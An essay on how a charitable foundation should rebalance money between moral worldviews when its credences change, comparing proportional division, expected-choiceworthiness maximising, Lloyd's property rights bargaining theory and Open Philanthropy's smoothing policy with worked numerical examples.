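# Rebalancing resources between moral worldviews when credences change

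## Credences, shares and what can change them

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what one morally ought to do that remains after one has settled the relevant facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate it with Alice, who has £20 and could buy either a restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what each purchase would do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she is unsure whether she may buy the meal. Charitable foundations face the same kind of doubt with far larger sums, and some respond by dividing their money among the moral outlooks they take seriously. Each outlook's share depends partly on how plausible the foundation finds it, and people change their minds about that. Rebalancing means changing the shares after setting them. Philosophers and funders disagree about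 when, and how far, a foundation should rebalance after a change of mind.

Imagine a foundation that gives away 100 units of money a year. Its director is undecided between two moral outlooks. According to the human-centred outlook, only humans count morally, and malaria nets are the best purchase. According to the animal-inclusive outlook, a chicken counts for at least a hundredth as much as a human, and campaigns to get hens out of cages do far more good than nets. The director's credence in an outlook is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. Hers is 0.6 in the human-centred outlook and 0.4 in the animal-inclusive one.

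Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give away most of their fortune, calls outlooks like these "worldviews". A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs, about facts and methods as well as morality, that favours one kind of giving. One person might hold the human-centred worldview because she thinks people have special duties to other people, another because he distrusts any attempt to put a number on the moral weight of a hen. Philosophers usually write about moral theories, which contain no beliefs about ordinary facts. A bucket is the money that a foundation reserves for one worldview and spends by that worldview's standards. A worldview's share is the fraction of the resources directed by its standards.

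### Why divide the money at all

Proportional division sets each share equal to the matching credence, so the director puts 60 units into the human-centred bucket and 40 into the animal-inclusive one. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) define the principle as requiring someone with x% credence in a moral theory to use x% of her "overall endowment of resources" as that theory recommends. The principle suits money, which divides easily, but it gives no guidance on whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, because that act can't be divided.

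Its main rival is the rule that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend, maximising expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an act, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons for doing it. The rule has the decision-maker multiply each theory's figure by her credence in that theory, add up the results and choose the act with the highest total. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant try this on Jane, who is giving away her fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming pills is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the ratio is the other way round. If she spends d% on deworming and the rest on soup kitchens, the choiceworthiness of her giving is 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d on the deworming theory and d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d on the soup-kitchen theory. The expected total is

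0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d,

which is largest when d is 100. Jane should give everything to deworming, although she thinks there is a 40% chance that this is the wrong place for it.

If everything at stake on the soup-kitchen theory were ten times as large, the expected total would be 2,060 − 13.6d, and the whole fortune would go to the soup kitchens, even though Jane finds that theory less likely. (Any multiple above 1.5 is enough.) A theory in which she had 1% credence would also get all the money if its stakes were more than 99 times as large as the other theory's. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism. Avoiding it is a large part of the motive for dividing money by credence, because a theory with 1% credence then gets 1% of the money, however much is at stake if it is true. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same problem arises in ordinary decisions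 under uncertainty about facts, for example when there is a tiny probability of an infinitely good heaven, and they expect the same solution to work in both cases. They may be right, but they concede that nobody has yet found a wholly satisfactory solution, and a foundation has to set next year's budget without one.

The choice of unit can also change where the money goes, as Open Philanthropy described in 2018 using the same pair of worldviews. Suppose the animal-inclusive view has a little over 10% credence. If an improved human life is the fixed unit, a chicken's life is worth at least 0.01 units on that view and nothing on the human-centred one, so its expected worth is above 0.001 units. Chickens are so cheap to help that most of the money then goes to them. If an improved chicken's life is the fixed unit instead, a human life is worth under 100 units on the animal-inclusive view and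 an astronomical number on the human-centred one, so nearly all the money goes to humans, even though the credences are the same. Open Philanthropy found the first calculation more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing between them, a choice that separate buckets make unnecessary.

Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2016 for what he called worldview diversification. He reasoned that any of several worldviews might turn out, on better reflection, to be the one to act on, and that money put behind any single one soon brings diminishing returns. For some causes, he roughly guessed that ten times the money would do only twice the good. Suppose a funder has ten worldviews and one is five times as good as each of the others. Spreading the money evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while concentrating it on the best achieves 5 × 2 = 10. Karnofsky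 accepted that this reasoning fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

He added an argument from fairness, which asks what people with different values would agree to before they knew which of them would end up rich. *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, likened the deal to friends buying lottery tickets together and promising to split any winnings. He also expected to change his mind, and a funder with staff and contacts in several fields can expand quickly in whichever of them looks best ten years later.

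None of this means that each worldview's share must equal its credence. In 2018, Open Philanthropy listed credence as one of several considerations, along with how much is at stake on each worldview, the deals that worldviews might make if they were people, and practical benefits such as a reputation for knowing many fields. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant also treat proportional division as only a starting point. They imagine Jane, whose credence is split evenly between a theory on which it is good to create happy people and one on which it is wrong to create anybody. If she gave half her money to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the effects would cancel out, which on both theories is no better than burning the money. Spending it on malaria nets is better than nothing on both theories. So they imagine that each theory has a representative who owns half the money, and that the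 two sign a contract to spend all of it on nets.

### A share of each year's money, or of all of it

"Sixty per cent" can mean 60% of what the foundation spends each year or 60% of what it will ever spend. The two readings give the same budget as long as the credences stay fixed and each year offers much the same choices, but they can give different budgets once a credence changes. Suppose the foundation plans to give 100 units a year for ten years, and the director's credences swap after five years, to 0.4 for the human-centred worldview and 0.6 for the animal-inclusive one. If shares apply to each year's money, she spends 40 units on nets and 60 on hens in the sixth year. If they apply to the ten-year total, the human-centred bucket is due 400 units and has already received 300. That leaves 100 units for the remaining five years, so she spends 20 on nets and 80 on hens in the sixth year.

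The readings can also differ when credences stay the same. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, imagines each moral theory as an agent who owns part of the decision-maker's resources and can trade it. In one of his examples, two theories have credence 0.5 each, and there are 100 units to spend now and 100 later. What matters most on one theory can only be bought now, and what matters most on the other can only be bought later. If the agents split the money equally in both periods, the outcome is worth 750 on each theory. If one agent directs all the money now and the other directs all of it later, the outcome is worth 1,100 on each, so requiring an equal split in each period would make things worse on both theories. Under the second arrangement, each agent has 100% of the money in one period and 0% in the other, but still has half of the total.

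The phrase "overall endowment" in Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's definition suggests that shares are of all the resources rather than of each year's spending, though the difference doesn't matter for Jane, who gives her fortune away all at once. Open Philanthropy likewise stated most of its shares as percentages of "all available capital" and allowed each bucket a separate standard for deciding whether to give now or save. Its staff budgeted this way in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, assuming that work on the long-term future would end up with 30–50% of all the organisation's funding and asking what yearly spending would use that up in 20 to 50 years.

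Planning over a whole lifetime is demanding. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss this difficulty as the "problem of small worlds", which Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt raised against bargaining theories of this kind. Such a theory can give one answer when a person makes her choices one at a time and another when she makes them together. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the right unit is whatever plan the person can decide on now. Most people can settle two or three choices together, though hardly anyone can settle every choice for the rest of her life. For a foundation, the right unit is probably longer than a year's budget and much shorter than its whole existence.

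### What can change an allocation

The director's budget may change for any of four reasons.

- A moral credence changes: she reads a new argument that species membership is morally irrelevant, and her credence in the animal-inclusive worldview goes from 0.4 to 0.5.
- An empirical belief changes: a study persuades her that hens suffer much less in cages than she had supposed.
- The available money changes: the shares that fund the foundation lose half their value, and the yearly 100 units become 50.
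- The opportunities change: a government takes over the distribution of nets, and the human-centred bucket has nothing nearly as good left to buy.

Only a new moral credence or a new empirical belief counts here as a change of belief. A market crash gives the director no reason to think better or worse of either worldview, so the shares stay at 60% and 40% while the sums fall to 30 and 20. New opportunities are harder to classify, because some funders let them alter the shares even when every credence stays the same. Open Philanthropy wanted to give more money to worldviews when they had opportunities that were unusually good by their own standards. Its example was a chance to improve two million years of human life for $1 million, which was about a thousand times better than the usual human-centred grant but still less than half as good as cage-free campaigns by a common measure. It saw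 a strong intuitive case for making the grant.

In practice the reasons come mixed. Karnofsky wrote in 2018 that over three years he had come to put much more weight on the worldview that gives priority to the long-term future. He had met better arguments about the value of creating future people, which is a moral matter. He had also come to think there was at least a 10% chance that civilisation, if it survives the next few centuries, becomes vast, very good to live in and hard to destroy, which is a belief about facts. And he now thought there was neglected, useful work to pay for. A rule that ties shares to moral credences alone would need somebody to separate these strands, and I doubt

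 that anyone could do so precisely.

### How a credence moves

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use "moral information" for any argument, experience or intuition that should change how strongly someone believes a fundamental moral claim. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose the director asks a panel of philosophers to attack the best argument for counting chickens. Her credences are still 0.4 in the animal-inclusive worldview and 0.6 in the human-centred one. She thinks the argument would survive with probability 0.9 if the animal-inclusive worldview is right, and with probability 0.4 if the human-centred one is right, since bad arguments sometimes survive. The probability that the animal-inclusive worldview is right and the argument survives is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The probability that the human-centred worldview is right and the argument survives is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The argument therefore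 has a 0.60 probability of surviving, and if it does, her credence in the animal-inclusive worldview should rise to 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.6. If the argument fails, which has a probability of 0.40, that credence should drop to (0.4 × 0.1) / 0.40 = 0.1.

Before the panel reports, then, she expects to end up at 0.6 with probability 0.6 and at 0.1 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4, exactly where she is now. This holds whatever the numbers. For a theory T and possible pieces of evidence E, exactly one of which will turn up,

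Σ P(E) × P(T given E) = Σ P(T and E) = P(T).

A coherent agent's expected future credence equals their present credence. Such an agent can think a rise more likely than a fall, as the director does, but the possible fall must then be larger, so that the two balance. If the director could foresee that a year among animal advocates would move her credence to 0.6 whatever she learned there, then either she already has grounds for 0.6 and should move today, or the shift won't be a response to evidence and Bayes' rule doesn't justify it. Real people do drift in predictable ways, but the equality holds for the idealised reasoner whom Lloyd, for one, assumes throughout.

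An example from MacAskill and colleagues has the same structure. The head of a foundation has $10 million to give. She has 1% credence that sparing a hen from a cage is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life, and 99% credence that it is worth nothing. If she could learn the truth for certain, she should expect a 1% chance of finding that hens matter and a 99% chance of finding that they don't, so her expected credence is still 1%. On their figures, she should nonetheless pay up to $3.7 million for the information, because if hens do matter she would redirect the grant to something 38 times as good.

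### Three answers to a changed credence

Suppose the argument holds up under the panel's review, and the director's credence in the animal-inclusive worldview rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Under a following rule, which sets shares equal to current credences whenever these change, she immediately gives 40% to nets and 60% to hens. Under a holding rule, which keeps shares fixed or changes them only slowly, at set dates, or after large changes in credence, she keeps 60% for nets and 40% for hens for now. Under an advance agreement, she applies the rule for future shares that representatives of the two worldviews would have accepted before anyone knew how credences or events would turn out.

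## The case for following current credences

Lloyd gives the fullest argument for reallocating resources as soon as credences change. His property rights theory treats a morally uncertain person as a small economy. He imagines a theory-agent for each moral theory that is certain the theory is true and wants whatever the theory ranks highest. Each theory-agent owns a fraction of the person's resources equal to her credence in its theory. It can buy anything that she could buy, trade with the other agents, and sign contracts with them about present and future spending. On this theory, she ought to do whatever the agents' purchases add up to once they have no further deals to make.

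Lloyd imagines Kathleen, who is choosing both a career and a charity. Each agent owns some of the hours in her working life as well as some of her money. If one theory ranks climate research highest and the other ranks donations to global health highest, the climate agent may pay the health agent for some of its hours. If Kathleen starts out in debt, the agents take on the debt in the same proportions.

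Lloyd borrows from markets because he thinks moral uncertainty is partly a problem of scarcity. With unlimited money, the foundation director choosing between nets and hens could satisfy both worldviews and would hardly need to know which was right. Societies cope with scarcity by settling who owns what and letting owners trade, and well-informed owners only accept trades that leave them better off. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explored a similar scheme of internal bargaining, in which the agents also receive resources in proportion to credence.

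### The dead hand of past credences

Contracts make it harder to say what should happen when credences change. One agent may give up resources this year in return for resources next year, and the director may change her mind in between. Lloyd considers an agent who is waiting for repayment when most of the credence in its theory moves to another. He thinks the agent's claim should shrink. He argues that the director shouldn't be governed by "the dead hand of her past credences", and that a theory she has largely repudiated shouldn't keep much influence over what she does.

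The intuition that spending should follow current credences is strongest when credence in a worldview collapses. Suppose the director's plans commit all of next year's budget to a worldview in which she once had 50% credence and now has 1%. If she sticks to them, she will spend the whole budget in a way she is 99% sure is wrong, only because of a credence she no longer holds.

Lloyd makes a parallel argument about ordinary evidence, using a case he calls Risk. A decision-maker has 100 units to spend now and a 20% chance of receiving another 100 later. Her credence is split evenly between two theories, each represented by an agent. She could spend the later money in two ways, each harmful on one of the theories, but the harm is much worse on one theory than on the other. The agent with more to lose therefore takes out a kind of insurance. It now buys what the other agent wants, and in return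 the other agent promises to spend about 25 of its 50 later units on the use the insured agent prefers. If the money comes, 75.21 of the 100 units go to that use.

When the money does come, Lloyd argues that the decision-maker should do what the agents would have agreed to had she known all along that it was coming, even though the obvious response is to carry out the contract. The insured agent would have got much worse terms under that agreement, so only 55.04 units now go to the use it prefers. Lloyd thinks a theory shouldn't benefit from the decision-maker's earlier ignorance.

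He applies a single procedure to both kinds of change. At each choice, the decision-maker imagines the theory-agents working in order through every choice she has faced in her life, including this one. Even in the past choices, the agents have shares equal to her credences today and know everything she knows today. They spend, trade and sign contracts as usual, and they expect others to keep any contract about later choices. She then does whatever the agents do in the last choice. At her next choice, she discards this model and builds a new one. In effect, she acts as she would if she had always had her present credences and evidence.

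It follows that two people who have faced the same choices, and who now have the same credences and evidence, should act alike, whatever they used to believe. Lloyd's procedure therefore rules out path dependence that comes from past credences.

However, the procedure doesn't compensate for the past. If the director's credences swap halfway through her ten-year plan, and the agents have nothing to gain by trading, she spends 40 units on nets and 60 on hens in the sixth year. She doesn't try to recover the 100 units that nets have received beyond what her new credences would have given them, because in the model the agents spent 40 and 60 in the earlier years too.

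### A bargain overtaken by a change of mind

Lloyd's procedure does more when the agents have traded across time, as they do in his example Priorities, with 100 units to spend now and 100 later. One good is on sale only now, another only later, and a third, the fallback, at both times. On what I'll call the early theory, a unit of the early good is worth 10, a unit of the fallback 2 and a unit of the late good 1. On the late theory, the early good is worth 1, the fallback 2 and the late good 10.

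With credence split evenly, the agents agree to spend the first 100 units on the early good and the second 100 on the late good. The late theory's agent has to contribute first, giving up 50 units that it would otherwise have spent on the fallback. In return, it is due the early agent's 50 units from the second 100.

In Lloyd's example, the credences always stay even. Suppose instead that, after the first 100 units have been spent on the early good, credence in the early theory rises to 0.8 and credence in the late theory falls to 0.2. The late good gets all 100 new units if the decision-maker honours the contract, and 20 if she ignores it and divides them by credence. Lloyd's procedure gives it an amount between these. He doesn't work through the example with changing credences, so the calculation below applies his procedure but isn't taken from his paper.

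Let a be the number of units spent on the early good at the first date, and b the number spent on the late good at the second. The rest goes on the fallback. The totals on the early theory (u₁) and the late theory (u₂) are

u₁ = 10a + 2(100 − a) + 2(100 − b) + b = 400 + 8a − b

u₂ = a + 2(100 − a) + 2(100 − b) + 10b = 400 − a + 8b.

The procedure gives the early agent 80 units at each date and the late agent 20. Without a deal, the early agent buys 80 units of the early good, then 80 of the fallback. The late agent buys 20 of the fallback, then 20 of the late good. So a is 80 and b is 20, which makes the totals 1,020 on the early theory and 480 on the late one.

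Raising both a and b by one unit adds 7 to each total, so the agents will keep raising them until one reaches 100. If a is 100, the late theory's total is 300 + 8b, which is at least 480 when b is 22.5 or more. If b is 100, the early theory's total is 300 + 8a, which is at least 1,020 when a is 90 or more. On a graph of a against b, the deals that both agents would accept, and that nobody could improve for both, form a bent line from a = 100, b = 22.5 to a = 100, b = 100, and then to a = 90, b = 100. The further along this line a deal is, the more the late agent likes it and the less the early agent does.

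To choose among such deals, Lloyd tentatively adopts a rule called Position Maximin. The rule is to find, for each deal, the fraction of acceptable deals that each agent likes no better than that one, and then to select the deal whose smaller fraction is largest. When two agents rank the deals in opposite orders, the selected deal is the midpoint of the line. This line is 77.5 + 10 = 87.5 units long, so its midpoint is 43.75 units from the start, where a is 100 and b is 22.5 + 43.75 = 66.25. The early good should therefore have got all of the first 100 units, as it did, and the late good should get 66.25 of the second 100.

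The late theory's claim keeps shrinking as credence in it falls. The late good gets 88.75 units at a credence of 0.4, about 51 at 0.1, and about 5 at 0.01. This fits the view that a rejected theory should lose its influence. A small shift in credence also has only a small effect.

The number depends heavily on the bargaining rule, though. Moral Marketplace Theory, Kaczmarek and colleagues' successor to Lloyd's theory, replaces Position Maximin with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two agents' gains over having no deal. It has no rule for changing credences, but using the Nash solution in Lloyd's procedure still gives the late good 100 units, as under the old contract. The late good's claim starts to shrink only when credence in the late theory drops just below 0.2. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*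 (2019) uses a version that gives more weight to the gains of theories with more credence. With Lloyd's no-deal point, this version gives the late good 54 units.

The unweighted version also depends, oddly, on how we count theories. If we count the early theory as two identical theories with 0.4 credence each, the late good gets 75 units instead of 100, although nothing of moral substance has changed. Lloyd's answer and the weighted one stay the same. That seems to me a good reason to prefer either of them when credences change, since people often shift credence between near-copies of the same view.

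### A rule without shares

Someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness also goes by her present credences, but she has no shares to rebalance and no internal contracts to honour. Lloyd compares the two approaches in a case that he calls Distribution, which has the same credences and the same five-to-one ratios as Jane's choice between deworming and soup kitchens. Here the donor is an investment banker, the likelier theory favours global health charities, and the other favours helping future generations. Let c be the banker's credence in the health theory and h the percentage of her donations that goes to health. The expected total is

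c(100 + 4h) + (1 − c)(500 − 4h) = 500 − 400c + (8c − 4)h.

The term containing h is positive when c is above 0.5 and negative when c is below 0.5, so the whole budget goes to health in the first case and to future generations in the second. A fall in credence from 0.51 to 0.49 moves all the money, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.51 moves none. If shares were proportional to credence, the first fall would move 2% of the budget and the second would move 44%.

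It seems strange for a foundation to move its whole budget because of a change in credence too small for anyone to notice in themselves. A maximiser can reply that, near the threshold, the wrong choice lowers expected value very little. At a credence of 0.51, giving everything to health scores 304 and giving everything to future generations scores 296.

The sudden switch also depends on every dollar doing as much good as the last. If each theory values only its own cause, and the value rises with the logarithm of the money spent, then someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness gives health a share of the budget equal to her credence in the theory that values it. If value rises with the square root of the money instead, a credence of 0.6 gives health about 69% of the budget. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that a maximiser will sometimes divide money proportionally, but they regard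 this as a coincidence that requires returns to diminish at just the right rate. Still, most causes have diminishing returns, so a maximiser's budget will usually change less abruptly than it does in Distribution.

In Priorities, a maximiser would give the late good all 100 units after changing her mind. If the two theories measure value on the same scale, the expected value of a unit of the late good is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, compared with 2 for the fallback. She would switch to the fallback only if her credence in the late theory fell below one ninth.

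| Rule applied at the second date | Units for the late good | Units for the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Honour the contract made at 50/50 | 100 | 0 |
| Divide only the new money, 80/20 | 20 | 80 |
| Lloyd's procedure | 66.25 | 33.75 |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | 100 | 0 |

So the maximiser does exactly what the old contract required, but she does it because so much is at stake if the late theory is true. The second rule probably does worst in the table. If she had applied it at 50/50 from the beginning, she would have done worse on both theories than by trading. Other rules applied to one choice at a time have the same weakness. For example, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options in each choice as equally large on every theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, this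 rule can recommend a series of acts that is worse than some available alternative on every theory the person takes seriously. A good case for following current credences therefore can't just be a case for splitting each year's money afresh.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness requires comparing how much is at stake on different theories, and philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons make sense. Lloyd denies that they do. His example uses total utilitarianism, on which one should maximise the sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism, on which one should maximise happiness per person. Suppose a unit of total happiness matters as much on the first theory as a unit of average happiness does on the second. Then raising the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness makes 12 billion times as much difference on total utilitarianism as on average utilitarianism,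 which is implausible. Giving each unit of total happiness much less weight has equally implausible results in other cases, such as adding a billion people while lowering average happiness by 0.1%.

This disagreement affects which changes of mind should move money. Suppose the banker stays 40% confident that future generations should come first, but moves that credence to a version of the view on which the stakes are a hundred times larger. If stakes can be compared in this way, a maximiser sends the whole budget to future generations. On Lloyd's theory the allocation stays the same, because the credences are still 60% and 40%. Lloyd concedes that this would count against his theory if such comparisons were possible. I think it would count heavily, since people seem to change their minds about how much things matter as well as whether they matter.

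Defenders of maximising often argue by analogy with uncertainty about facts. Lloyd replies that the analogy fails over a long series of choices. Someone who bets repeatedly on the roll of a die can expect good and bad luck to even out, but someone who acts on the wrong moral theory gets every choice of that type wrong, so the errors won't even out over ten more years of giving. This is a reason for a foundation not to commit everything to the most likely theory year after year, though it doesn't show that the foundation must instead divide its money in exact proportion to its credences.

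### What an answer would be worth

If shares never moved, a foundation would have little reason to pay for moral research, because nothing it learned could change the budget. Lloyd shows that moral information is valuable when shares follow credence. His decision-maker has 50% credence in each of two theories and 100 units to spend on goods X, Y and Z. On one theory, a unit of X is worth 10, a unit of Y 9, and a unit of Z minus 10. On the other, the values of X and Z are swapped. If the agents representing the two theories each spent half the units on their favourite good, the total value would be 0 on both theories. So they agree to buy only Y, which gives a total of 900 on both.

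Before spending anything, she can pay an infallible oracle w units of choiceworthiness to tell her which theory is true. She will then have full credence in that theory, and its agent will own all 100 units of resources and buy 1,000 worth of its favourite good. Each agent is certain that its own theory is true, so it expects the oracle to name that theory. It therefore compares 1,000 − w with the 900 it expects without the oracle, and both agents agree to consult the oracle at any price below 100.

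Someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness would set the same limit. Without the oracle, her best option is to spend everything on Y, which has an expected choiceworthiness of 900. With the oracle, she gets 1,000 − w whichever theory is true.

The match is partly an accident of the numbers. Recall the foundation head with $10 million to give and 1% credence that hens matter, who on MacAskill and colleagues' figures should pay up to $3.7 million to find out. On Lloyd's theory, the agent who is certain that hens don't matter already owns $9.9 million and expects the answer to bring it only the remaining $100,000. It won't pay more than that. The agent for hens would happily pay far more, but $100,000 is all it has. So the foundation should pay at most $100,000, a thirty-seventh of the maximiser's limit. (Lloyd doesn't discuss this case, and the figure assumes that money spent on hens is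 worth nothing to the other agent.)

The limit is so low because an agent that is certain of its theory sees no risk of being wrong. The foundation head isn't certain, and the research is worth buying for her because there is a 1% chance that it will overturn her plans. Lloyd's theory gives moral research some value, but it seems likely to undervalue research into unlikely moral views, since the main benefit of that research is to correct the dominant view.

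### Bargains between imaginary agents

In Priorities, the late theory's agent kept its side of the bargain at the first date. At the second, Lloyd's procedure gives it 66.25 units, although it was promised 100. Between people, this would be a breach of contract, and having become richer since the agreement would hardly excuse the early theory's agent.

No actual people are parties to the contract between theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe talk of theories bargaining as "only metaphorical", and the late theory has no feelings or plans that a smaller payment could upset. If the foundation has made promises to actual grantees, they may have a complaint against it, but that complaint doesn't depend on any contract between theories. Lloyd would not describe the smaller payment as a breach either. On his procedure, the late agent counts as having owned 20% of the resources all along,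 so it was never in a position to make the contract for 100 units.

That seems a sound defence against the charge of wronging somebody, but it leaves Lloyd with a different problem. If a debt between imaginary agents is no reason to pay 100 units, it is hard to see why it would be a reason to pay 66.25 instead of 20. He has to answer that the model finds a better compromise between the theories than splitting each period's money does. That is true, provided the decision-maker acted on the same compromise at the earlier date.

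Suppose she didn't, because she was almost certain of the late theory. Almost all of the first 100 units then went on the fallback, which is better than the early good according to the late theory. Now her credences move to 0.8 for the early theory and 0.2 for the late one. Lloyd's procedure ignores her past credences, so it again gives the late good 66.25 units of the new money. In the model, the extra 46.25 units pay for the late agent's help in buying the early good. In reality she bought almost none of the early good, so the theory in which she now has 80% credence loses those units in return for help that was never given.

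Lloyd discusses a related case, in which the decision-maker fails to do what she ought at the first date. He says the later prescription still stands, and the early agent gets what it paid for in the sense that it determined what she ought to have done. She can fairly be reproached for not doing it. This reply doesn't apply to someone who changed her mind. She did what she ought to have done given her credences at the time, so she can't be reproached, and the early theory neither received the goods nor determined what she ought to buy.

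The insurance case causes more trouble because the loss is foreseeable from the start. With no contract, the insured theory's expected total is 0 and the insurer's is 100. The contract raises these to 35.71 and 114.71, so both agents sign. But if the decision-maker follows Lloyd's procedure at both dates, she buys what the insurer wants now and then, if the extra money arrives, revises the payout downwards. This is like an insurance company taking the premiums and then, after every fire, paying only what it would have offered a customer whose house was certain to burn down. The insured theory's expected total falls to about −33, which is worse than if the agents had never traded, while the insurer's rises to about 143. These last two totals follow from Lloyd's figures, though he doesn't calculate them.

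The agents in the model sign only because they expect the contract to be kept. Lloyd points out that this involves no contradiction, because each model applies to only one choice and is then out of date. Even so, the decision-maker can see in advance that she won't act on the plan she now judges best, even though the plan will have covered everything that happens. This dynamic inconsistency can leave her with a series of acts that is worse, on a theory she takes seriously, than dividing the money at each date.

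One solution is to treat changes in moral credence differently from events that a contract covers. When the extra money arrives, the decision-maker has no reason to think less of the insured theory, and the contract already covers what to do. She could honour contracts about such events and still reduce the claims of a theory that she has come to disbelieve. Lloyd's procedure would then update the moral credences, but not the evidence about events that a contract had provided for. The dead-hand argument is more persuasive about repudiated theories than about insurance, so this exception barely weakens the argument. However, the difficulty returns if the agents also sign contracts that provide for changes in credence, since they would then have foreseen a change of mind and agreed terms for it.

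## The case for holding shares steady

Theory-agents can transfer money to each other instantly and at no cost, but a foundation can't move money between fields that easily. If the director's credences swap and she moves 20 units a year from nets to hens, she has to wind down grants in one field and find people who know the other. She may have to undo this when her credences next change. A holding rule reduces this disruption, but it leaves her shares lagging behind her credences.

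### Budgets that specialists can plan around

Open Philanthropy set out a policy of this kind in 2018, under the heading "Smoothing and inertia". Stable yearly budgets had helped its specialist staff to plan. They also reduced the need to compare grants across causes. Comparing every grant with every other cause was impractical because one specialist held much of the knowledge about a grant, while other people held much of the knowledge about the alternatives. The organisation preferred to judge how good the opportunities in a field tended to be, set a budget, and let the specialist choose most of the grants.

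Knowledge and contacts also take years to build. Karnofsky (2014), in *The Importance of Committing to Causes*, reported that people often kept their ideas to themselves until they believed a funder was serious. In a first conversation with his organisation, a criminal justice team at the Pew Charitable Trusts didn't mention that it needed money. This came out only when the organisation said it was actively looking for grants to make. Michael Clemens, an economist who studies migration, brought proposals only after the organisation said it intended to fund work on labour mobility. Karnofsky concluded that a funder committed for several years could invite ideas without warning people that the money might not last.

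If he is right, a bucket with an unstable share will attract worse proposals even in years when its share doesn't fall. His evidence is a funder's own anecdotes about a few early grants. Still, the mechanism is plausible, since few people will spend weeks on a proposal for a funder who may soon lose interest.

Open Philanthropy therefore expected to stay in a field long enough to have an effect and judge its work fairly. It would make a rough guess at the right allocation, follow the resulting plans for a significant time, and revisit them only periodically. If the best budget for a field was well below the current one, the organisation might take several years to reduce it. It thought staying in a field that was going well would often be easier than switching to one that looked slightly better in the abstract, because switching burdens the funder and others. It did not quantify that burden.

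The smoothing applied especially to cuts, which Open Philanthropy thought were much harder to make than increases. A growing foundation can sometimes avoid cuts. Suppose the director's yearly budget rises from 100 units to 150 just as her credences swap. She can keep nets at 60 units and raise hens from 40 to 90, which changes the shares to 40% and 60% without a cut to either. With a constant budget, she could increase one bucket only by cutting the other.

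None of the funders and philosophers discussed so far defends shares that never change. The closest thing to it is a rule Open Philanthropy adopted for "straightforward charity", meaning help for the less fortunate that doesn't depend on exotic or speculative claims. It planned to give 10% of its money to this bucket, mostly through the recommendations of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Half would go out yearly, as 5% of each year's giving for as long as the organisation was active, and the other half whenever it would do the most good. The yearly 5% was partly meant to show good values, which a funder that has stopped giving can't do through past generosity. But this minimum applies to only one bucket, was chosen for reasons other than credence, and leaves the other 95% free to move.

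### Noise in moral judgement

Moral credences are rough judgements, so if the director wrote hers down every January, some of the change from year to year would be error. If each number misses her considered view by about 5 points, in a random direction, successive numbers will typically differ by about 7 points (5 × √2) even if her considered view never changes. A rule that made shares follow these numbers would move money back and forth for no reason.

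In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) measured this kind of instability. They asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six scenarios, then asked them again about a week later. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not"). The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.66. People changed 49% of their ratings, and in 14% of cases they crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The reversal rate ranged from 8% to 20% across scenarios.

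The participants were members of the public giving quick verdicts on hard cases. A foundation director who has spent years on the moral status of chickens probably has more stable judgements, and some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. Still, the study makes it hard to assume that a moral judgement recorded on one day is accurate to within a few points.

However, someone who favours a following rule can accept all this. If readings are noisy, the director can take more of them, average them over several years, or ask her colleagues and use the median, as Open Philanthropy planned to do with its staff's estimates. She can then set the shares equal to the improved figure. Once she has measured her credences better, noise gives her no further reason to let the shares differ from them.

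### A test for too much movement

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) derive a limit on how much a rational person should expect to change her mind. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and zero at certainty. They measure movement by the sum of the squared changes in credence. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

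The proof needs only the fact that her expected future credence equals her present one. If p is her credence now and q her credence after the next piece of evidence, then E[q] = p, so

expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p².

In the example of the director's panel of philosophers, her credence of 0.4 would rise to 0.6 with probability 0.6 and fall to 0.1 with probability 0.4. The expected movement is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. Her uncertainty would fall from 0.24 to an expected 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.18, a drop of the same 0.06.

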